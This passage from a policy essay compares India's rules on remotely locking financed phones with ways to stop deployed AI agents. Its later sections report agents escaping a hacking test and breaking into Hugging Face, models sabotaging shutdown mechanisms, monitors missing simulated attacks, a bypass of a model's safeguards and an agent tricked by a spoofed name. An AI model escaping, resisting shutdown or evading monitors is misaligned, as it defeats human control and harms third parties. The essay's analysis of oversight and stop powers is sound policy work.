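The rules bar the lender and its lock provider from accessing or using personal data on the phone, such as contacts, texts, call logs, photos and location history, for any purpose. American lenders that track cars by GPS face no comparable federal ban.

This covers data that a lender might take from a phone, but the RBI's reported concern in 2024 was about data that lenders gave to manufacturers. A company that operates the lock will usually learn that the borrower has defaulted, because it receives the command to lock the phone. A separate clause allows a lender to give its employees and recovery agencies only the information they need for their work, but it is debatable whether a phone maker counts as a recovery agency.

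The lender, its lock provider or both must have the lock certified by the phone's maker or the operating system platform, if they offer certification. The RBI added this requirement after respondents asked it to keep out unlicensed and unreliable software, according to ThePrint's *RBI bars banks from disabling mobile devices of defaulting borrowers* (2026). Certification should make badly written locks less common, but it is less useful as an independent check on Samsung phones, because Samsung sells its own lock for the phones whose locks it would be certifying.

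After the borrower repays the loan, the lender must promptly give up control of the phone or disable the lock. The draft required the lender to uninstall the software, which may be impossible when the lock is built into the phone. If the borrower has to remove an app, the lender must explain how. Borrowers may also end the lender's control sooner by repaying early.

### What a late unlock costs the lender

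The final rules require the lender to remove the restrictions within one hour of "realisation of the dues", which appears to mean when the lender receives the money. The draft started the hour when the borrower made good the default. Under the final rules, if a payment takes a day to arrive, the phone could stay restricted for that day without the lender breaking the rule.

A lender that wrongfully restricts a phone, or is at fault for unlocking one late, owes the borrower ₹250 an hour (about $2.60) until it corrects the problem. The borrower does not have to prove a loss. A fixed rate also avoids the argument the CFPB faced over USASF's borrowers, when it needed expert evidence before a judge would accept its flat amounts. A full day costs the lender ₹6,000, more than two monthly payments on FIDC's typical loan.

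But the total cannot exceed the amount of the loan. The number of hours until a lender reaches the cap is the loan divided by 250:

- A ₹15,000 loan reaches the cap after 60 hours, or two and a half days.
- A ₹25,000 loan reaches it after 100 hours, or just over four days.

If a lender wrongly locks a phone bought with a ₹15,000 loan at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the hourly compensation reaches its cap at 6 a.m. on Monday, possibly before the lender's staff have read the borrower's complaint. The lender would owe no more hourly compensation if it left the phone locked for another month. The cap may also apply to the loan as a whole, since it limits the "total compensation payable". In that case, a lender that had already paid the full amount would owe no further hourly compensation for wrongly locking the same phone again.

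The lender would still have some reasons to fix the phone. A borrower whose phone is wrongly locked may refuse to make the remaining payments. The lender must also run a complaints process, and the RBI can act against lenders that break its rules. Every lender's policy must also provide compensation for losses caused by recovery actions that break the rules. This compensation has no cap of its own, but a lender could argue that the cap on hourly payments covers it too.

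These incentives are weakest after the borrower's final payment. The lender has all its money, and the borrower may not come back for another loan. Requiring the lender to keep paying by the hour, at a lower rate, after the cap would have given it a reason to keep looking for the error.

FIDC had asked for a single payment of ₹250, however long the delay. It argued that an hourly charge could make small loans unprofitable and that some delays are beyond a lender's control, such as those caused by a failed link between computer systems or a phone with no internet connection. The single payment would have been much worse for borrowers, because after the first hour a longer delay would have cost the lender nothing more. The RBI kept the hourly rate but excused delays that aren't the lender's fault.

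The exception leaves room for dispute, because a lender could blame an outage on its lock provider even though the lender chose that provider. The lender has a weaker excuse for leaving an offline phone locked if the lock accepts a PIN, as Samsung's does, because staff can read the PIN to the borrower in a call.

### Lenders, phone makers and critics

The phone industry welcomed the draft. Pankaj Mohindroo, chairman of the India Cellular and Electronics Association, said in NewKerala's *RBI's New Rule on Phone Service Disablement for Loan Defaulters* (2026) that the halt had hurt lending in smaller towns and for cheaper phones. He said that a first smartphone that used to cost ₹4,000 to ₹5,000 now costs ₹10,000 to ₹15,000, and that about 500 million Indians who should have one do not. His members have an interest in selling phones, but his argument is basically the same as the one for locks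 in Uganda.

*What happens when the collateral is the phone in your hand*, a newsletter from FinBox, which sells lending software, also supported the draft and called the alternative "worse on every count". That goes too far, because the halt did protect people from losing their phones, whatever its effect on credit.

Most criticism of the plan had come in 2025, before the RBI published any safeguards. Business Today (2025) quoted Srikanth L., founder of the consumer group CashlessConsumer, as saying that locking "weaponizes access to essential technology". In Deccan Herald's *A phone locking app controlled by private lenders is a bad idea*, the corporate adviser Srinath Sridharan and the technologist Anand Venkatanarayanan argued that a borrower whose income is delayed would lose the means to look for work, receive payments and make emergency calls.

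The final rules address some of these concerns. Emergency SOS stays on, and a lender may not stop a borrower from working. But a borrower with no job could still lose internet access after a month, which would make it harder to find one.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also called consent illusory, because someone who badly needs a phone must accept the lock or go without the loan. The rules make the lock easier to notice in the contract but do not require lenders to offer a loan without a lock.

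Their technical objection is harder to dismiss. Software that can lock a phone can often also track its use, read messages and install other software. They asked who would check that lenders used it only for locking. The rules ban the use of personal data, and certification may catch some unsafe software before lenders use it, but neither measure guarantees that anyone will inspect what a lender does with the software afterwards. The ban also wouldn't stop someone who stole a lender's password, as in the Austin case.

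Critics also proposed alternatives to locking. Basis Point Insight's *Phone-Lock for Loan Default* recommended adjusting interest rates, scoring borrowers better, sending reminders and rescheduling debts. Lenders can do all of these with or without a lock. Reminders alone are unlikely to replace a lock, judging by the Uganda trial, where borrowers without a lock also got reminders. Better scoring would reduce unaffordable loans, but it would also turn away some of the people Mohindroo wants to reach.

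### What lenders have to build by January

No lender will have restricted a phone under these rules before January, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work. Corporate Professionals advises lenders to rewrite their loan agreements, give borrowers a live view of any restrictions and test their unlocking process early. A lender could not lock a phone under an older agreement that doesn't expressly permit restrictions and describe the procedure.

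To meet the one-hour deadline, lenders will have to recognise a borrower's repayment, match it to the right account and send an unlock command, even at night and on public holidays. This is difficult, and USASF often failed at similar steps. The ₹250 payment gives Indian lenders a reason to do better, provided that borrowers know about it and lenders pay it without resisting.

Lenders' systems will also record the time of each payment, restriction and unlock. From those records, the RBI could calculate how often lenders wrongly lock phones and how long they take to correct the mistake, which no outsider could do for American cars. The clauses on phone locking do not require lenders to publish these figures.

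Lending figures alone will be a poor guide to whether the rules expand credit. Mohindroo expected phone shipments to fall by 5% to 7% in 2026 amid global economic uncertainty, while rising product costs pushed up the total value of sales. If phone loans increase in 2027, the return of phone locking may be the cause, but higher prices could also lead more people to borrow because they can't pay in cash.

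## Who can stop a deployed AI agent today

An AI agent runs on equipment and accounts that belong to several companies, and each company can stop only its own part. A phone lender, by contrast, needs only one lock because everything it wants to switch off is on the borrower's phone.

A food wholesaler might use an AI agent to check stock, order from suppliers, book lorries and pay invoices. The agent consists of a model and a program. The model runs on the model provider's servers and produces text, such as a request to order 200 crates of tomatoes. The program runs on a server that the wholesaler rents from a cloud company. It sends instructions to the model and carries out the model's requests using credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys to the wholesaler's email, bank and supplier accounts.

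An AI model can't carry out actions by itself. Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model asked to send an email produces only a request, which has no effect until a separate program acts on it. That program is conventional software, so closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

### Four places to stop the agent

| Place | Who controls it | What the stop does | What it leaves running |
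|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | The wholesaler | Ends the agent's work on that server | The model, and any other copy of the program |
| The model service | The model provider | Ends the supply of new answers | The program, which can retry or call another model, and requests already issued |
| The rented server | The cloud company | Shuts down the program | The model, and any copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
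| Accounts and credentials | The wholesaler, its bank and its suppliers | Blocks one way of acting | The model and the program, which may try another way |

None of these ways to stop the agent can recall an order, a payment or an email it has already sent. If the wholesaler stops the agent after it buys the tomatoes but before it books a lorry, 200 crates will sit at the supplier's depot. Perez also counts the chips and the power supply as places to stop an agent, but cutting the power may corrupt the logs the wholesaler would need to find out what the agent had done.

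Credentials allow the finest control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The wholesaler could block a suspicious payment while letting the agent continue to count stock. MuleSoft promises that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for the credentials the product manages, but the block presumably would not cover a password the agent obtained some other way.

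Some agents stop too easily. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. The Austin intruder, by contrast, needed a colleague's password to disable cars.

### The provider's control of the account

The model provider's control of the wholesaler's account is the closest counterpart to a lender's switch. The provider can refuse requests from one customer and later accept them again, without touching the customer's computers. It might refuse them over an unpaid bill or because it thinks the customer has broken its usage rules. The cloud company has similar control over the rented server.

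The wholesaler's contracts mainly determine how much notice it gets, whether it can appeal and how it gets the service back. American law gives it little other protection. Even Virginia's unusually detailed software statute lets a supplier cancel access to a hosted service without notice.

The wholesaler can protect itself by setting up the program to switch to a second provider's model. The agent would then keep running through a billing dispute, but it would also keep running if the first provider had cut it off for misbehaving.

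The law occasionally requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a provider must do so within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, but Perez notes that it keeps running for everyone else who licenses it.

### Loans and licences on AI chips

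The cloud company may have borrowed against its AI chips. If it defaults, its lender has a clearer right to disable them than a car lender has to disable a family car. Chips in a data centre would normally count as equipment under Article 9, so the lender could make them unusable without going to court, as long as it did not breach the peace. The wholesaler's agent might then stop even though the wholesaler had paid every bill.

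A lender would have good reason not to disable the chips, because they would then earn nothing towards the debt. Unlike an old solar unit, they may also be worth repossessing and selling.

AI chips could also have their own locks. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. Like a pay-as-you-go solar unit, such a chip would stop working unless someone renewed its permission. The proposal concerns national security rather than debt, and in the versions Perez describes, the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need strengthening against people who try to bypass them.

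### Who notices the problem

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and reached the open internet. Around 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the attack on its own systems, but it had no control over the agents, their model or the servers they ran on.

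OpenAI has since added an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous, Axios reports. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Pausing an agent when in doubt does little harm in a test, but it would do more if the agent were halfway through a customer's job.

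The monitor may also miss the problem. Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model describes a test of the company's own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results can't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

An agent may resist being stopped. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Telling them to allow the shutdown was not enough to prevent this. The trials used artificial situations. In a benchmark of more realistic ones, resisting shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. The results are still a good reason to put the off-switch somewhere the agent cannot reach,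 such as the account or the server.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous-looking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

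The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the bypass was too narrow to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

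Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. This finding supports Anthropic's objection, though it comes from the company that most wanted the order lifted. The government's side is harder to judge because, as Perez notes, the directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated.

Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
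- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so the product that returned after nineteen days was slightly less useful to some customers.

These customers had not missed payments or broken any rules. The government wanted to exclude only some of them, but Anthropic's systems could not identify which ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would make a future stop more precise, but companies would have to collect more personal information from people who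 may never be targeted.

Anthropic did not oppose government stops in principle but wanted them to follow "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The Pentagon's objection to a vendor's control

In June the government relied on Anthropic's ability to withdraw a model. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had argued that a vendor with such power was a security risk.

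The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

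Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its "ideological" views. The Pentagon's lawyers also told the court that the company could have "an operational veto" over lawful uses, and that the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. The lawyer added that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude if it was unsuitable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

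The June withdrawal, which Anthropic did not choose to make, showed that the company could quickly withdraw models it offered as a service. It doesn't settle who was right, because it didn't show that Anthropic could switch off a copy running on military systems. The Pentagon's fear is reasonable in general, since Logisticon shut down Revlon's warehouses over a disputed bill. But a buyer can deal with that risk in the contract or by choosing another supplier, and both are milder than labelling the vendor a security risk.

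On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already ruled for Anthropic over a parallel designation under a different law, and the judge called the government's record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government replied that the two designations are distinct actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

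On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What European law provides

The EU AI Act has one rule about a stop button and several about taking products off the market. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that orders tomatoes.

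Perez objects that the Act requires a button without settling who may order someone to press it, or on what evidence. The Act also leaves "safe state" undefined. The wholesaler's agent might need to book the lorry before it could halt safely, while an agent making fraudulent payments would need to stop at once.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its own use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the supplier and the authorities. But the deployer often knows little about the model and has to rely on what the supplier tells it.

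The duty to build the stop can also fall on a company poorly placed to carry it out. If a business puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the Act treats that business as the system's provider. The company that built the original must cooperate and share information, but it is no longer the provider of that system, even if it still runs the underlying model.

Articles 79 to 83 let national authorities require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it. Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Refusal can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a product that an authority has had time to investigate, but they would do little about an agent that is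 already emptying a bank account. No authority can shut the agent down itself.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no AI-specific law that lets an authority halt a running system. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Congress had not passed the bill by early October, when Perez listed it as referred to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, with Moran as its only co-sponsor.

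The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This would cover the biggest model providers but not the wholesaler, and probably not a cloud company that only rents out servers.

These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures are similar to the way a lender gradually restricts a financed phone.

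The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
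- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill may not cover either the June withdrawal or the Hugging Face attack, though Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both. The worry in June was that a person could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had died. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, which the bill excludes, although the government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped.

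A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its activity records, tell operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify that compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

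Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from the system would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

The bill's review process leaves out the people who rely on the system. The wholesaler might get a notice that its agent was about to stop, but only the model provider could ask for reconsideration. The bill also sets no conditions for turning the system back on.

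### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez also studied past cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Of 1,400 incidents, Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

The study did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol, and the mall withdrew its robots within days.

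Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations stopped systems in 76 cases, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the necessary legal authority or institution and 126 lacked the technology.

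For agents the balance was reversed, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about a system like the wholesaler's.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the initial coding without seeing each other's answers, using definitions that Perez had fixed beforehand. They agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80% of incidents. The study reports a kappa of 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, which is high because most incidents had no stop.

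The models agreed less often on whether a stop had been feasible, doing so in 60% of incidents. Perez resolved disagreements with a procedure set in advance and personally decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that the coding is right.

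The 80% figure does not measure how often AI failures in general go unstopped, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a problem that someone stopped in time is less likely to reach the news. The split between legal and technical gaps depends on a coding rule that counts harms from deepfakes and similar material on platforms as legal gaps. Someone who doubts that platforms can reliably filter such material would call many of these gaps technical.

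### Seven binding stop rules out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Of these, only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law deal with a system that is already running. The other four provide for suspending a service or withdrawing a customer's right to use it.

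Seven out of forty somewhat understates how much the law does. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which take much the same approach, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. Several others, such as the OECD's AI principles, are voluntary by design.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many officials hold the power and no institution is dedicated to using it. Of the seven, Vietnam allocates responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall.

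None of the forty provides for stopping an agent in several places at once or covers the servers, chips or power supply it runs on. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances, but none provides for halting a model customers are already using.

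## How far the comparison with lenders holds

The case for applying lessons from lenders to AI agents can be set out in five steps:

1. A switch-holder whose interests differ from the user's will sometimes stop the product too readily.
2. The switch-holder bears little of the cost when it is wrong.
3. The user cannot easily avoid the switch or contest a stop.
4. Companies that hold off-switches over AI agents are in a similar position.
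5. Someone outside those companies should therefore limit how they use the switch.

USASF fits the description well. It disabled thousands of cars without grounds, and the losses fell on its borrowers, most of whom could do little about it. AI companies are less clearly in the same position, because their customers are often businesses and their incentives are different.

### A provider earns money while the agent runs

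Gertler and colleagues found in Uganda that a lender gains from having a lock. A model provider that charges for use, however, loses income when it suspends the food wholesaler's agent, so it has a good reason not to do so too readily.

When a customer stops paying, an AI provider has more reason than a solar company to act quickly, because every answer the model gives that customer uses the provider's computing power.

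When a system might need to be stopped because it is dangerous, the worry is often that the provider will act too late. Perez points out that whoever profits from a system's operation may have little incentive to interrupt it. A provider might hesitate to suspend a large customer on weak evidence that its agent is harming somebody else. Fear of bad publicity could instead make a provider suspend too readily, because one disaster in the news may hurt it more than a hundred needless suspensions that nobody reports.

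Governments can also stop things too readily. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the ban, criticising the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second ban to the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost on the Gulf Coast, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The ban may still have been right, since another blowout could have done more harm. But most of the harm from the ban fell on companies and workers, so giving the switch to a public authority doesn't ensure that whoever uses it will suffer the consequences of a mistake.

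### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Business customers can punish a provider by leaving, warning other customers or suing, which most subprime borrowers cannot do to a lender. A stop can also harm the provider, as when Anthropic lost the use of two new products in the June 2026 withdrawal.

Reputation deters wrongful stops only if other customers can recognize them. If a provider suspends an account for "suspicious activity", outsiders will rarely know whether it had good reason. The customer's loss can also be far larger than the bill in dispute, as Revlon's was, and software contracts often exclude liability for losses of that kind.

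Even a customer with a strong legal claim may be unable to collect damages if the supplier has no money. The appeals judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, describes a small maker of surgical staplers that cut off the world's largest distributor of medical supplies. The distributor had just confirmed that their contract would renew, and it was holding unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. Posner considered the threatened harm irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent, so damages awarded after a trial might never be paid. A supplier close to failure also has little to fear from a lawsuit. USASF's borrowers had the same problem when it went bankrupt.

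### What a business customer can do about it

The stapler case is also good evidence against treating businesses like car buyers. Within a month, the distributor had found a replacement product and a judge had ordered the supplier to tell dealers that the distributor was still authorised. Mary Bolender had neither option when her car would not start and her daughter needed to go to hospital.

A large deployer can bargain for notice before a suspension, or pay for a second provider, and competition between providers makes both easier. A small deployer usually has to accept standard terms, and a month is a long time to wait for a court if an agent pays the company's invoices every day. A second provider doesn't help if a government order covers both providers. Competition also lets the deployer of an agent that really is dangerous move it to whichever provider has the weakest checks.

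An accusation of danger is harder to contest than a bill. A customer accused of not paying has its own bank records, but one whose agent is accused of trying to break into a supplier's systems may have logs of what the agent did and still be unable to examine the model to find out why. Perez contrasts this with aviation, where airlines don't build their aircraft but do employ engineers who can challenge the manufacturer's account.

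The argument for outside limits is therefore strong for small deployers and weaker for large ones in a billing dispute, where a negotiated contract and a court may be enough. It is strongest for people who depend on the agent but have no contract with the provider, such as the shops waiting for the wholesaler's tomatoes. When the reason for a stop is danger, rules against needless stops would not be enough. They would also need to cover failures to stop, since a provider may prefer to keep a profitable agent running.

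### Why a debt can wait and an intrusion cannot

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for an off-switch to work. Someone has to spot the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A lender locking a financed phone rarely has trouble meeting any of them. It knows the date of the missed payment, and it needs to lock only the phone.

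A missed payment harms the lender, which chose to make the loan and can charge other borrowers more to cover the loss. Hugging Face had made no such choice when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In lending, people outside the contract are mostly harmed by the remote shutoff, as Bolender's daughter was. With an AI agent, they may be harmed either by letting it run or by stopping it.

A debt will still exist after a hearing. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), Margarita Fuentes had been paying for a stove and a stereo for more than a year and owed only about $200 when she and the seller, Firestone, got into a dispute over servicing the stove. Firestone filled in a form, a court clerk signed it, and a deputy sheriff took both items the same day. In a companion case, a deputy sheriff in a custody fight with his former wife over their son used the same kind of procedure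 to have the boy's clothes, furniture and toys seized.

The Court held that Fuentes should first have had notice and a chance to be heard. Firestone had to post a bond worth twice the value of the goods, but the bond did not replace those protections. It did not matter that the loss might be temporary or that the printed contract allowed repossession. The ruling applied to seizures by state officers, not to a lender that sends its own disable command, and the Court narrowed it two years later. The ruling is still a good argument for giving notice before a stop for non-payment.

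The Court also accepted that an important enough public interest could justify seizing property without a prior hearing. Stopping an intrusion could well be such an interest. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. In such cases the hearing can come afterwards. Perez cites the Clean Air Act, which lets the US environmental regulator issue an immediate order when it has no time to sue, but only for up to sixty days.

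Scale is another difference. A lender normally decides about one borrower at a time, whereas a model provider can stop thousands of deployers with a single decision, so a mistake affects all of them at once.

An agent may also be halfway through a job. A starter-interrupt device is meant to prevent only the next start. Similarly, when a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a modern train, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. An agent may not have such an obvious place to stop.

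Stopping a machine at the wrong moment can be disastrous. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. AI adds a further difficulty, because unlike trains and phones, some AI systems have acted to avoid being stopped.

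### How sure a switch-holder should be

These differences affect how much evidence a switch-holder needs. Let p be the probability that a stop is justified, H the harm that a justified stop prevents, and C the cost of a wrong one. On average, stopping prevents pH of harm and causes (1 − p)C of needless loss. The switch-holder should therefore stop when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

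Posner used a formula of this kind for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that apply until a trial. Under the formula, a judge should grant one if the harm to the plaintiff from refusing it, multiplied by the plaintiff's chance of winning, exceeds the harm to the defendant from granting it, multiplied by the defendant's chance of winning. Harm to third parties counts on whichever side it falls. Posner presented the formula as a summary of how courts already decided these cases, and he did not want it to become a "quantitative straitjacket".

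In the examples below, the $500 is the amount a court awarded for each of USASF's wrongful disablements. The other figures are invented.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong stop (C) | Harm a right stop prevents (H) | Stop if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one borrower's car today | $500 | $50 | 91% |
| Stop one agent suspected of an intrusion | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% |
| Stop 1,000 deployers' agents to halt one intrusion | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 91% |

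The $50 is what the lender gains by disabling the car today instead of waiting to check the account. If 10 out of 100 such disablements are wrong, the lender gains $4,500 on the other 90 but the wronged borrowers lose $5,000, so the policy does more harm than good.

The provider should stop an agent suspected of an intrusion even if the suspicion is probably wrong. Ninety-nine needless stops would cost $990,000, slightly less than the harm from one intrusion. But if the provider cannot tell which of 1,000 customers is running the dangerous agent and has to stop them all, it needs to be as sure as the car lender. A provider that can stop one customer at a time can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

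The thresholds depend heavily on the invented figures. If disabling the car today saved the lender $500 instead of $50, the threshold would fall from 91% to 50%.

### Who pays, and who estimates the harm

The rule counts everyone's losses equally, but whoever holds the switch may count only their own. If the lender bears a tenth of the borrower's $500 loss, perhaps because few borrowers complain, a wrong disablement costs it $50. Counting only its own losses, the lender would disable the car whenever it was more than 50% sure, instead of the 91% the rule requires.

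A provider can have the opposite problem. Suppose it would bear the full $10,000 cost of wrongly stopping a customer, but only $10,000 of the $1 million harm from an intrusion, because strangers would bear the rest. It would then stop the customer only if the chance of an intrusion were above 50%, when the threshold should be 1%. So even if a lender and a provider both weighed their own costs correctly, the lender would stop too soon and the provider too late. India's hourly payment for a wrongful lock corrects the lender's calculation by making the lender bear more of the borrower's loss. A similar payment for wrongly stopping an agent would make the provider even slower to stop a dangerous one, unless the provider also had to pay for more of the harm to strangers.

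Whoever estimates H also has a lot of influence over the result. If a provider claims that an agent could do $1 million of damage when the true figure is $100,000, the threshold falls from about 9% to 1%. A provider in a billing dispute might be tempted to describe the dispute as a security problem. Courts deal with exaggeration partly by requiring the side seeking an injunction to post a bond, which the other side can claim against if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The stapler distributor posted $5 million. Posner notes that a bond only caps what the injured side can recover, and that side must still prove its loss.

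The formula also assumes that the only choices are to stop or to do nothing. A lender that is 80% sure can phone the borrower instead. A provider may be able to block only an agent's payments, which makes a mistake less harmful and so justifies acting on less evidence. Even a justified stop does some harm, such as leaving Ugandan borrowers who really were behind without light at night. H should be the harm prevented minus the harm the stop causes.

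### When a monitor raises the alarm again and again

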